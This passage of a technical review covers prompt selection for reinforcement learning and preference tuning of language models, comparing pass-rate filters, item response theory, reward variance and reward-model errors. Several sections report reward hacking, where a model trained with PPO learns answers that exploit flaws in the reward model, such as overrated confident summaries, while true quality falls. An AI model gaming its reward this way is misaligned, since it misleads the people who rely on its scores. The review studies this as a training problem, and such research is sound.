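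Their method found such prompts 12.1 times as fast as filtering by sampled answers on the MATH dataset, and 16.9 times as fast on DeepScaleR. These speedups apply only to the search for prompts. Training still requires a full group of answers for each chosen prompt, so the whole run speeds up by much less. In training overall, the method either scored highest or reached a comparable score in much less time.

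#### Keeping a running count

*CurES* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's pass rate from the answers that training already produces. It models the rate with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters count correct and wrong answers. If one of the first four answers is correct, the estimate is 0.25. If five of the next eight are correct, the total is six out of twelve and the estimate rises to 0.5.

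The method then samples prompts with probability proportional to exp(√(p(1 − p))/τ), where a small τ concentrates training on medium pass rates. At τ = 0.1, a prompt with a 50% pass rate is about seven times as likely to be sampled as one at 10%, and about 150 times as likely as one at 0%. The method never permanently excludes a prompt. It also allocates more answers to prompts whose answers update the model in more varied directions, mostly those with medium pass rates.

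The counts go out of date as the model improves. In the example above, the current pass rate may be well over 0.5, but the first four answers still lower the estimate. Zeng and colleagues therefore divide the data into 15 parts, train for ten steps on each, and restart the counts for each part with four new answers per prompt. For a part with 20,000 prompts, that would take 80,000 answers, nearly as many as the roughly 82,000 used in ten steps of training.

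Prompt selection raised GRPO's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks from 41.6 to 44.9 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 47.6 to 52.4 for a 7-billion-parameter one. *SPEED-RL*, by comparison, reached 41.3 and 48.8. On one benchmark, the method matched plain GRPO's best result in less than a fifth of the steps, though the number of steps doesn't include the answers generated for fresh counts. The gain also depended on the training algorithm. With REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, the smaller model gained eight points, but the larger one scored 49.6 with selection and 50.2 without it.

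*Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) points out another weakness of keeping separate counts for every prompt. Prompts that the method rarely picks get few new observations, so a prompt that the model couldn't solve at the start may keep its low estimate long after the model could solve it. The paper proposes a small model that learns from all prompts, as in the method of Gao, Kim and colleagues, and so can use results on other prompts to revise its estimate for this one.

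#### Matching difficulty to competence

In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues use a formula that resembles the Rasch model. They give the language model a competence C and each problem a difficulty D, and take σ(C − D) as the expected pass rate. Each time a problem comes up, they subtract the observed pass rate from the expected one. D is the average of these differences over the problem's history, and C is the negative of the average D across all problems. Half of each batch comes from problems with D just above C, and half from problems with D just below it.

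D is the average of expected minus observed results, so its size can never exceed 1. It resembles the difficulty b of item response theory, but a Rasch fit adjusts b until expected and observed results agree. If C is 0 and the model always solves a certain problem, D settles at −0.40, because σ(0.40) − 1 = −0.40. The formula then predicts a 60% pass rate for that problem, although the actual rate is 100%.

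The ranking is still sensible because, once the values settle, a lower pass rate always means a higher D. Unlike a pass-rate filter, which relies on the last eight answers, D averages over many steps. In one example, the model had solved two problems in all eight of its latest answers to each. In 32 new attempts, it solved one every time and the other only 69% of the time, and the second already had the higher D. The drawback of this averaging is that old results count as much as new ones.

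Kong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH and tested it on six benchmarks. Their competence-based method averaged 45.9, compared with 44.1 for choosing problems at random, 44.4 for ordering them from easy to hard by the dataset's labels, and 44.7 for favouring problems with low pass rates. Discarding unanimous groups and resampling, as in the mildest filter of Bae and colleagues, scored 45.5 but took 2.33 times as long. On a programming benchmark, the competence-based method and resampling both scored about 18.3, against 15.2 for random choice. The evidence that the competence formula saves time is therefore clearer than the evidence that it improves the final model.

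| Study | How it finds prompts | Baseline | Result | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues | Samples a group, keeps those in a band | GRPO on all prompts | +3.8 points (3B), +2.2 (7B) | Answers to rejected prompts |
| Gao, Kim and colleagues | Predicts pass rate with a value model | Filtering by sampled answers | 12 to 17 times faster search | Training the value model |
| Zeng and colleagues | Updates a count for each prompt | GRPO on all prompts | +3.3 points (1.5B), +4.8 (7B) | Four answers per prompt for every fresh count |
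| Kong and colleagues | Matches average past difficulty to competence | Random choice | +1.8 points (7B) | Slow reaction to recent progress |

The gains in points can't be used to rank the methods because they come from different benchmarks and training budgets. Among these results, only the comparison by Kong and colleagues indicates how much a more elaborate method adds beyond simply removing unanimous groups.

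### The hardest tenth

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They ask which tenth of a dataset a developer should train on, and answer that it is the tenth on which the starting model fails most often. They sampled five answers to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, and ten to each problem in a smaller task about tracking shuffled objects. Then they trained each model with GRPO for 1,000 steps on one tenth of the problems. The table gives the improvement in accuracy, in percentage points:

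| Task and model | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3 4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3 14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K, Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Shuffled objects, Qwen3 4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled objects, Qwen3 14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
| Shuffled objects, Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

The largest gain here is 39 points, although the abstract reports 47%. Pikus and colleagues stress the contrast between the hardest and easiest problems, which is over 30 points in two of these rows. Training on the hardest problems beat random choice by one to five points on GSM8K. The lead over random choice was larger on shuffled objects, but there each tenth contained only about 12 training problems and the test set 125. On a set of 15 much harder competition problems, training on the hardest tenth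 was the only choice that beat the starting model, by one problem.

"Hardest" and "medium" describe a problem's rank within the dataset, not a fixed pass rate. If the model solves most of a dataset, a problem near the median is easy. This was the case on GSM8K, where the medium tenth produced mixed groups in 19% to 25% of training steps and the hardest tenth in 30% to 40%. A problem with a 50% pass rate would produce them 99% of the time. The hardest tenth was closer to the useful range and stayed there longer because the model mastered it more slowly.

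Five answers are also too few to distinguish a hard problem from an impossible one. A problem with a pass rate of 20% has a 33% chance of failing all five times, so the model could sometimes solve some of the "hardest" problems even before training. A collection like NuminaMath probably contains many more problems that a small model cannot solve at all, so choosing those with the lowest pass rates would mostly produce groups without a single correct answer. When Pikus and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with Llama 3.1 8B, which started from a much lower score, the advantage over random choice shrank to one point.

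When the subset is fixed, it also makes sense to start with problems that are slightly too hard, because the developer can't replace a problem once the model has learned it, as they could when drawing on the whole pool. With 12 problems and 1,000 steps, each problem comes up about 83 times, and an easy one stops being useful almost immediately.

Selecting problems by pass rate saves no annotation, because measuring the pass rate requires the correct answer to every problem in the pool. Pikus and colleagues nonetheless present their result as advice for developers with little money for annotation. Selection also saved no sampling on GSM8K, where measuring difficulty took about 37,000 sampled answers and training took 8,000.

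### What item response theory has added

The methods described so far measure difficulty only for the model being trained. Four other lines of work use item response theory or something close to it, but for fine-tuning on given solutions instead of reinforcement learning. The difference matters because a model can imitate a worked solution to a problem it never solves, but it learns nothing from such a problem under GRPO.

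PUDF applies the theory most literally. It estimates difficulties from the answers of an artificial crowd, re-estimates the learner's ability during fine-tuning, and uses that ability estimate to set the maximum difficulty of the training examples. The schedule depends on difficulty and ability but not on discrimination.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ZPD Detector*, do without a crowd. The name refers to the zone of proximal development, an idea from educational psychology that people learn best from tasks just beyond what they can do alone. The method has four steps:

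1. Compute how improbable the model finds each reference answer, averaged over its words. If the model gets a question wrong although the reference answer seemed likely, raise the value to the dataset's average.
2. Rescale these values and treat them as Rasch difficulties b.
3. Find the ability θ that best fits the model's right and wrong answers.
4. Train on the examples with the highest p(1 − p), where p = σ(θ − b).

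Every discrimination equals 1, so the last step picks the examples whose rescaled improbability is closest to θ. The values of b come from one model's text probabilities rather than a response matrix. Trained on a tenth of GSM8K, Qwen3 8B scored 91.0 with this selection, 89.8 with random examples, 87.6 with the hardest and 81.1 with the easiest. On medical exam questions, the selection beat random choice by only half a point. Yang and colleagues did not compare their selection with one based on sampled pass rates, so the results support choosing examples of medium difficulty more than they support the Rasch model.

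#### Problems that mark a level

Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up*, come closest to using discrimination. They order models from weakest to strongest and look for transitional problems, which every model below a certain level fails and every model at or above it solves. In item response theory, the curve for such a problem is a vertical step, the limit of very high discrimination. The learner then trains on these problems level by level.

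The series consisted of Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, checkpoints from one training run, or one model given more and more worked examples in its prompt. On GSM8K, the curriculum beat random order, the reverse order, and orderings by problem length or number of reasoning steps. In chess, Inamdar and colleagues used Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of a chosen rating. Training it on puzzles from the next level up almost always improved its performance on that level the most.

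The transitional curriculum also beat a baseline that ranks problems by C-score, the number of models in the series that solve each problem, which is effectively a pass rate across models. The two methods rank transitional problems identically, because the number of models that solve such a problem determines its level. The advantage must therefore come from leaving out the other problems, which some weak models solve and some stronger ones fail. This is the best evidence in this group that the pattern of responses holds useful information beyond the pass rate.

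This evidence is limited because a clean step from failure to success can arise by chance. If six models each had a 50% chance of solving a problem, 5 of the 64 possible patterns would look transitional. Inamdar and colleagues also did not fit curves, so they could not distinguish a steep item from one that looked steep by chance. They gave every level equal training time and never mixed levels, so they did not test other schedules.

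#### Training at one difficulty, testing at another

A curriculum can safely concentrate on one difficulty level only if the learning carries over to others. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested this on six benchmarks. They estimated Rasch difficulties from the published results of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark, sorted the questions into ten equal bins, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the rest. Training helped most on neighbouring bins and less as the gap in difficulty grew. With a large gap, some models did worse than before fine-tuning. Training on only easy or only hard questions was not enough to improve results at every difficulty level.

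Human ideas of difficulty were a poor substitute for the fitted values. The number of reasoning steps correlated with Rasch difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. This may help explain why Kong and colleagues gained so little from the dataset's own difficulty labels.

The study provides no evidence on whether item response theory works better than a pass rate, because the two give nearly the same results here. When every respondent answers every question, the Rasch model ranks the questions in the same order as the share of respondents who got them right, so sorting by that share would have produced almost the same ten bins. The Rasch model has an advantage when respondents have answered different questions, or when the developer wants to place the learner on the same scale as the problems.

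| Study | Source of difficulty | Discrimination | Comparison with a pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Learner's past results | None | Better than sampling by the latest pass rate |
| Yang and colleagues | Learner's text probabilities | Fixed at 1 | None |
| Inamdar and colleagues | Series of models | A perfect step required, no estimate | Better than a pass rate across models |
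| Kordi and colleagues | Thousands of models | Equal for all questions | None; rankings nearly the same |

None of these studies chose training data using a separate discrimination estimate for each item. A simple test would be to select one set of prompts by pass rate and another by Fisher information from a two-parameter fit, then train the same model on each set with the same number of answers.

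### From checkable answers to learned rewards

A reward model scores responses on a continuous scale, so there is no pass rate. The natural replacement is the variance of its scores for the language model's answers to one prompt. For right-or-wrong rewards, this variance is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. Bae and colleagues also show that if the scores are normally distributed, the distance between the starting model and the best model under the penalty equals the variance divided by 2β², so their earlier approximation becomes exact. Their experiments cover only mathematics.

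Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance slows learning however accurate the reward model is. The training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least V^(−1/3), up to factors that do not depend on V, where V is the variance averaged over the training prompts. If V falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time grows tenfold. Learning slows because the gradient shrinks along with the variance, and so do the higher derivatives that might otherwise let the gradient recover quickly.

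A reward model can rank all responses correctly and still have this problem, for instance if it scores the likely ones 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Razin and colleagues built such a model for an experiment with Pythia 2.8B, a small language model. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of human judgement, and compressed its scores without changing their order. The compressed model had perfect accuracy, while five ordinary reward models had accuracies of 59% to 66% on the language model's own answers. With all the models on a common scale, the compressed model's scores had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Training with the compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones.

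Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a less accurate reward model raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM's scores directly. With longer training, the true reward under the less accurate model levelled off earlier and could fall. Across this handful of reward models, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the early gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

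These experiments compare reward models on a fixed set of prompts. The mathematics also applies to single prompts. A prompt whose answers all get nearly the same score produces a small gradient, so dropping such prompts would probably save computation. Razin and colleagues did not test a rule for choosing prompts, however.

Learned scores are almost never exactly equal, so a filter for unanimous groups would remove almost nothing. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which hides how small the differences are. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 lead to the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, namely −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the small differences are noise, the model learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences. To prevent this, a developer would have to set a minimum variance before normalising. The main experiments of Razin and colleagues used RLOO,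 which subtracts a mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

With learned rewards, the average score also cannot replace the variance, because a prompt with an average score of 2 may have answers that all score 2, or answers that score 0 and 4. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average is the pass rate, which determines the variance.

A more serious difference is that the variance of a learned score includes the reward model's own errors, whereas when a checker is reliable, a mixed group contains answers that really are right and answers that really are wrong. Suppose the answers to one prompt differ in true quality with a variance of 1, and the reward model adds independent errors with a variance of 0.25. For a second prompt, these variances are 0.1 and 2. A filter that selects for high variance would choose the second prompt, because its total variance is 2.1 against 1.25, even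 though the correlation between score and quality is only 0.22, compared with 0.89 for the first.

Razin and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest variance for every language model they tried, and training with it led to the largest increase in its own score, but the true reward did not rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. The best of the four also depended on the language model, so a developer has to measure both variance and accuracy on answers from the language model being trained.

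## What goes wrong when a reward model judges difficulty

A reward model's errors affect every rule that selects data by its scores. Mean reward has the further problem that it compares different prompts, while most preference labels compare answers to the same prompt and so contain no direct information about how scores should differ between prompts. Reward gaps and variance avoid this problem because they also compare answers to the same prompt.

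### An unknown constant for every prompt

Suppose two reward models, X and Y, score two responses to each of two prompts:

| Reward model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 and 5 | 1 and 0 |
| Y | 1 and 0 | 6 and 5 |

The reward gap is 1 in every cell, so both models predict that the judge prefers the better response 73% of the time. X and Y fit the labels equally well, but by mean reward, X ranks prompt 2 as harder, while Y ranks prompt 1 as harder. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the constant that pairwise labels leave undetermined can differ for every prompt.

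The constant cancels out of the reward gap, the variance and the GRPO advantage, so X and Y would train a language model in the same way. A reward model can therefore work well in training and still be useless for ranking prompts by difficulty.

Real reward models do not set these constants freely, because the same network scores every prompt. If the network learns from the labels that refusals and obvious mistakes are bad, it will give low mean rewards to prompts that often produce them, and mean reward will track difficulty to some extent. But the constants can also depend on the prompt's subject, the network's starting weights or a penalty in the training objective. A developer might, for instance, lightly penalise the square of the sum of each pair's scores to keep rewards near zero. The best scores in the example would then be about 0.5 and −0.5 on both prompts, so the mean would be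 zero regardless of difficulty.

Comparing responses across prompts can determine the constants. If the judge compares the worse response to prompt 1 with the better response to prompt 2, X predicts a 98% chance that it prefers the response to prompt 1, and Y predicts 0.2%. A single label would therefore be almost enough to tell which model is right.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested comparisons across prompts for a different purpose, to train better reward models. They collected 40,000 labels comparing either two responses to the same prompt or random responses to different prompts, then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. Comparisons across prompts gave better results. The advantage was largest when the two responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, and it nearly disappeared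 when those two were the best and worst of ten.

The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), explains why. If rewards are normally distributed, two responses to different prompts differ more in reward, on average, than two responses to the same prompt, because the prompts' mean rewards also differ. If the means vary as much as the responses to one prompt do, the average difference is 41% larger. A judge who errs mostly when two rewards are close will therefore make fewer mistakes on pairs from different prompts.

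These experiments don't show that the resulting mean rewards measure difficulty. Picking the best of 500 answers to one prompt tests only the ranking within that prompt. The judge was an existing reward model, so the new models may have learned its arbitrary constant for each prompt. Human judges could provide more meaningful constants if they can reliably compare responses to different prompts. Even then, the comparisons would measure how much people like a response, and people might prefer a mediocre short story to a perfect answer to 7 × 8.

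### Dropping prompts with low mean reward

Xiao and colleagues provide the main evidence for mean reward as a measure of difficulty. They used Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B to score ten responses to each of the roughly 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, and called the quarter of prompts with the lowest mean reward hard. For training, they sampled five responses per prompt and paired the ones the same reward model scored highest and lowest as preference data for DPO.

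They compared the hardest quarter with three random samples of the same size from the other prompts. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, with the three samples averaged:

| Language model | Training prompts | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | None | 18.1% | 10.9% | 1,115 |
| | Hardest quarter | 24.2% | 18.8% | 1,502 |
| | Easier prompts | 29.5% | 32.1% | 2,112 |
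| Mistral 7B | None | 17.6% | 14.7% | 1,594 |
| | Hardest quarter | 26.0% | 23.1% | 1,718 |
| | Easier prompts | 28.6% | 28.3% | 2,031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 23.8% | 24.2% | 1,972 |
| | Hardest quarter | 34.3% | 38.3% | 2,059 |
| | Easier prompts | 34.8% | 38.7% | 2,221 |

Training on easier prompts helped Tulu and Mistral more, but it also made their answers longer. Tulu's answers were 41% longer than after training on hard prompts, and controlling for length reduced the advantage of easier prompts from 13 points to 5. When Xiao and colleagues trained on each quarter of the prompts separately, results improved steadily from the hardest quarter to the easiest.

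The advantage was less than half a point for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a more capable model handles hard prompts better. Tulu 3 8B is also a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, so any difference in capability would have to come from earlier training rather than size.

The practical recommendation is to keep only the easiest 30% of prompts. This raised Tulu's length-controlled win rate to 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for all prompts and 33.5% for a random 30%. For Mistral, the figures were 31.4%, 29.2% and 27.9%. Of the shares tested, 30% did best on AlpacaEval 2, so these gains may be slightly overstated. Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an AI judge, is a more independent check, and on it training on the easiest 30% beat training on all prompts by 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral.

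Three attempts to use the hard prompts failed with Tulu. Training from easy to hard gave 33.8%, slightly below random order. For the hardest prompts, choosing the preferred response from 20 samples instead of 5 gave 33.6% in one version and 33.2% in another. Taking the preferred response from Llama 3 70B gave 34.4% in one version, the same as ordinary training, and 26.1% in another.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that hard prompts exceed what the model can learn, and that the quality of the preferred responses was not the problem. But the experiments with 20 samples used the same reward model to choose the preferred response. If it scores answers to hard prompts badly, drawing more samples also gives it more chances to pick an answer it overrates. The results therefore do not show whether the problem was the language model's limits or the reward model's errors.

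A low reward may also mean that the prompt is flawed. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues assume that poor prompts produce responses of low and widely varying quality. They filter prompts by the quality of the rejected response and the reward gap, and report large performance gains. If some of the low-reward prompts in UltraFeedback are badly written, dropping them would help regardless of the model's capability.

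#### Agreement between measures

Xiao and colleagues checked their measure in several ways. The strongest check is that GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with it in more than 85% of cases. GPT-4o rated the prompts and not the responses, so its ratings could not simply reproduce the reward model's bias toward a certain style of answer. The two models may still tend to rate the same subjects as hard, though, and the earlier comparison with Brazilian exam questions showed how far a language model's difficulty estimates can differ from actual results.

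The ranking was also similar under another reward model, ArmoRM, with a correlation of 0.72. The two models' hardest quarters shared more than 9,400 prompts, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. Keeping the easiest 30% also improved Tulu when ArmoRM or a third reward model did both the selection and the labelling.

Such agreement could come from difficulty or from a bias that the reward models share. If difficulty accounts for 72% of the variance in each model's mean rewards and the rest is independent noise, the two sets of means have a correlation of 0.72 with each other and 0.85 with difficulty. If difficulty accounts for only 30% and a shared bias toward certain subjects or formats accounts for another 42%, the means still have a correlation of 0.72 with each other, but only 0.55 with difficulty. ArmoRM and the Skywork model had different training data and objectives, but both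 started from 8-billion-parameter Llama models, so some shared bias would not be surprising.

Nor does taking more samples remove bias. Xiao and colleagues found that the distribution of mean rewards looked much the same with 10 samples as with 20. This suggests that sampling noise is small, but a reward model that overrates polite answers will do so in all 20. (They also cite a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a p-value below 0.05 as support. A low p-value in this test is evidence that two distributions differ, although with 61,000 prompts even a trivial difference would produce one.)

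They acknowledge that biases in reward models can affect the measure and plan to use more varied models. A more direct test would be to compare mean reward with pass rate on prompts with checkable answers.

### Keeping prompts with low scores

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend the opposite in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their method, Pre-PPO, keeps the prompts with the lowest scores and discards the rest.

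A team at ByteDance added five million new prompts to a set of one million and trained a language model with PPO, but the results did not improve. The reward model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a reference answer, with 0.5 meaning equal quality. For reasoning tasks, the reference was a known correct solution. For other tasks, it was the answer that another reward model rated best among several the language model had generated before reinforcement learning.

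About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which was suspicious because a model that had not improved should beat the best of five of its own earlier answers only about one time in six. The team read the answers and found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and exploited flaws in the reward model. This problem became more frequent and severe as scores rose.

Pre-PPO therefore keeps only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores and adds them to the original million. Shen, Liu and colleagues describe these prompts as more challenging and less open to exploitation. Comparing against a reference answer to the same prompt also removes the unknown constant, so the score is closer to a reward gap than to a mean reward. They also normalise scores within each subject area, which stops one area from dominating the selection but hides any real difference in difficulty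 between areas.

On the harder of two test sets, Pre-PPO raised the overall score of a model with about 150 billion parameters from 34.0 to 35.1. With a model of about 25 billion parameters, it matched ordinary training for the first 2,000 steps, then kept improving while ordinary training levelled off. Keeping 10% of the new prompts worked better than keeping 20% or 50%. That supports choosing low-scoring prompts, but the experiments did not include a random 10% for comparison.

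It is also unclear whether Pre-PPO helped because it selected difficult prompts. It removed some mathematics and logic prompts as well as creative writing and role-play prompts, and putting the mathematics and logic prompts back improved results slightly. Shen, Liu and colleagues conclude that the harm came from the creative prompts, for which the reward model had no correct answer to refer to. So discarding prompts on which the score is easy to exploit may have mattered more than finding difficult ones.

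| | Xiao and colleagues | Shen, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Mean reward of ten answers | Score relative to a reference answer |
| Unknown constant per prompt | Remains | Cancels |
| Prompts kept | Highest 30% | Lowest 10% of the new prompts |
| Training | DPO on fixed pairs | PPO for up to 4,000 steps |
| Main concern | Prompts too hard for the model | Exploitation of the reward model |

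Both recommendations may be right in their own settings. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives a language model less opportunity to exploit flaws in a reward model than thousands of steps of PPO do. Neither study tested the other's rule, so the difference in training method is only a plausible explanation for their disagreement.

### Errors in the reward gap

The reward gap avoids the unknown constant but still contains the reward model's errors. Suppose the true gap and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy gap is their sum, so the expected true gap is half the proxy gap. For example, a proxy gap of 3 implies an expected true gap of 1.5. When the proxy gap is 0, the true gap still varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so it has a 16% chance of exceeding 1 in absolute value.

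The errors affect the two ends of the ranking very differently:

| Pairs selected | Average size of proxy gap | Average size of true gap | Proxy prefers the worse response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-gap tenth | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| All pairs | 1.1 | 0.8 | 25% |
| Smallest-gap tenth | 0.1 | 0.6 | 47.5% |

Pairs selected for large score gaps differ in quality by about half as much as their scores indicate. Selecting for small gaps yields pairs only slightly closer in quality than random ones, and if the same reward model also picks the preferred response, nearly half of the labels on those pairs are wrong. These results require no flaw in the reward model beyond random error. They fit the finding of Wibisono and colleagues that large gaps kept their advantage when the reward estimates were noisy.

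#### Small gaps that reflect ignorance

A small gap may mean only that the reward model cannot detect a real difference. Two proofs that differ by one minus sign look almost identical, but one may be wrong.

Shen, Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this. They sampled five responses per prompt and grouped the prompts by the edit distance between responses, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Where the responses differed by only a few edits, the reward model that had no correct answers to refer to gave them almost equal scores. Automatic checkers and the reward model that had correct answers scored them further apart. But the methods covered different kinds of tasks, and a small edit matters more in a calculation than in a story, so the comparison fits the explanation from ignorance but doesn't prove it.

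#### Difficulty for whom?

Gao and colleagues tested whether simpler measures could replace validation loss, their measure of how hard a labelled pair is for a model to learn. They divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, then compared the groups by ArmoRM score, GPT-4 rating and response length, looking at both the preferred response and the difference between the two responses. Difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative reward gaps, but the groups overlapped too much for any of these measures to identify difficult pairs reliably.

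ArmoRM may still have been right about quality. One pair of medium difficulty asked for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The preferred response was clearly better because it was correct and the other was not. The pair was still harder than most for Mistral 7B to learn, because the model was weak at arithmetic. The reward gap from an outside model measures how much the responses differ in quality, while validation loss measures how hard the preference is for a particular model to predict.

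Validation loss can also mislead, because a pair may seem easy only because of its style. In all three of the easiest pairs that Gao and colleagues print, the rejected response imitates an excited, giggling child. A model could predict these labels by learning to avoid that style, without understanding the questions. In one of the hardest pairs, by contrast, the prompt asked a yes-or-no question about World Cup tickets, and the preferred response was a rambling answer that began "Oh my gosh!" rather than the plain answer "Yes." These few printed pairs cannot show how often style affects the loss in this way.

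Length can have a similar effect on mean reward. As a hypothetical example, if a reward model added 0.4 points for every 100 words, a prompt that calls for a 500-word essay would gain 1.9 points over one that calls for a 20-word answer, even if the language model handled both equally well. None of these studies measured how much length changes a ranking of prompts. Some reward models have the opposite bias and give higher scores to short answers even when a question needs a detailed one.

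### When exploited prompts look mastered

Reinforcement learning makes these errors worse because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Suppose the true quality of answers to a prompt averages 0.5, and the reward model adds 2 points for a confident closing summary. At first no answer includes such a summary, and the mean reward is 0.5. After training, every answer includes one, but average true quality has fallen to 0.2 because the answers are less careful. The mean reward is now 2.2, so the prompt looks much easier.

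What happens next depends on the selection rule:

- A rule that drops mastered prompts removes this one. The language model keeps its bad habit, which may also affect other prompts.
- A rule that keeps easy prompts trains on it even more.
- A rule that selects for high variance may drop it, because every answer now gets the same bonus.
- A rule that sends only uncertain comparisons to a human judge may never ask about the summary, so the reward model is never corrected.

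Shen, Liu and colleagues found that many of the highest-scoring answers were exploits, which is direct evidence that exploited prompts can look mastered, although they do not report how many answers they read. They also tracked how long test scores kept rising under each kind of reward. On tasks with automatic checkers, scores rose throughout training. With a reward model that could refer to correct answers, they rose until about step 2,800. With an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, or one that could not refer to correct answers, they rose until about step 2,100 and then fell.

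A related warning sign is the run described earlier, in which a language model won most comparisons under a weak judge while losing much of its general ability. But none of these studies repeatedly selected prompts by a reward model's score and measured whether this made exploitation worse. Pre-PPO selected its prompts only once. The full feedback loop is therefore inferred from results on its separate parts.

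### Possible remedies

#### Separate models for selection and evaluation

If the same reward model selects the data and measures the result, its errors make the selection look more successful than it is. In the numerical example, the tenth of the data with the largest estimated gaps would appear to have an average gap of 2.9. Measuring with a different reward model, whose errors are independent and of the same size, would give the true average, 1.5.

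Real reward models often make similar errors. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the average from the second model would be 2.2. The developer would see a smaller gap than before and might take it as confirmation, although it would still be about 50% too large.

Xiao and colleagues used one reward model both to rank the prompts and to label the pairs, though they used a separate AI judge for the final evaluation. Labelling the pairs with another model would show how much of the trouble with hard prompts came from the original model's errors.

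#### Disagreement among reward models

When two reward models disagree about a pair, at least one is wrong, if the pair has a better response. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, use such disagreements to choose what to label. Their method, PMDC, works as follows:

1. Generate five responses to each of 1,000 prompts, using a varied set of language models.
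2. Score the responses with ten reward models, and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For every two reward models, find the ten response pairs on which their reward gaps differ most.
4. Ask a strong judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which response is better in each of the resulting 450 comparisons.

The unknown constants cancel because the method compares gaps within a prompt. It needs 450 judgements, whereas judging all the pairs would take 10,000. On 200 of the selected comparisons, the judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

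Skywork-Reward Gemma 2 27B agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its comparisons, and Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 3.1 8B on 24.9%. ArmoRM scored 48.3%, and the Llama-based Skywork model from the same family as the one Xiao and colleagues used scored 44.1%. The average over all ten models is close to 50% by design, because when two models prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them can match the judge. A score below 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model is worse than guessing in general. The last-placed model had ranked much higher on RewardBench 2, and it belongs to the same series as the reward model that agreed with most of the wrong benchmark labels described earlier.

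The rescaling could affect the ranking too. One extreme score can squeeze a model's other scores into a narrow range. Its largest disagreements with another model would then mostly be on pairs where the other model has a large score gap, and a model's preference is more often correct when the gap is large. Luo and colleagues did not test for this.

They also used the method to improve a reward model. After fine-tuning on 4,500 selected and judged pairs, the score of a model based on ArmoRM rose from 56.8% to 59.9% on RewardBench 2. It gained 4.5 points on mathematics but lost 5.4 on focus and 1.6 on safety. They did not train on 4,500 random pairs for comparison, so the gain could have come from the extra labels rather than from the choice of pairs.

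PMDC cannot find an error that all the reward models share. If all ten overrate confident summaries, they will agree on the pairs that contain them, and none of those pairs will reach the judge.

#### Human response times

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when two options are nearly equal. Response times could therefore measure the gap between two options without a reward model, and collecting them would take almost no extra effort.

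Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If r is the gap and the threshold is 1, the chance of choosing the better option is σ(2r) and the average decision time is tanh(r)/r, where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as r grows:

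| Gap r | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

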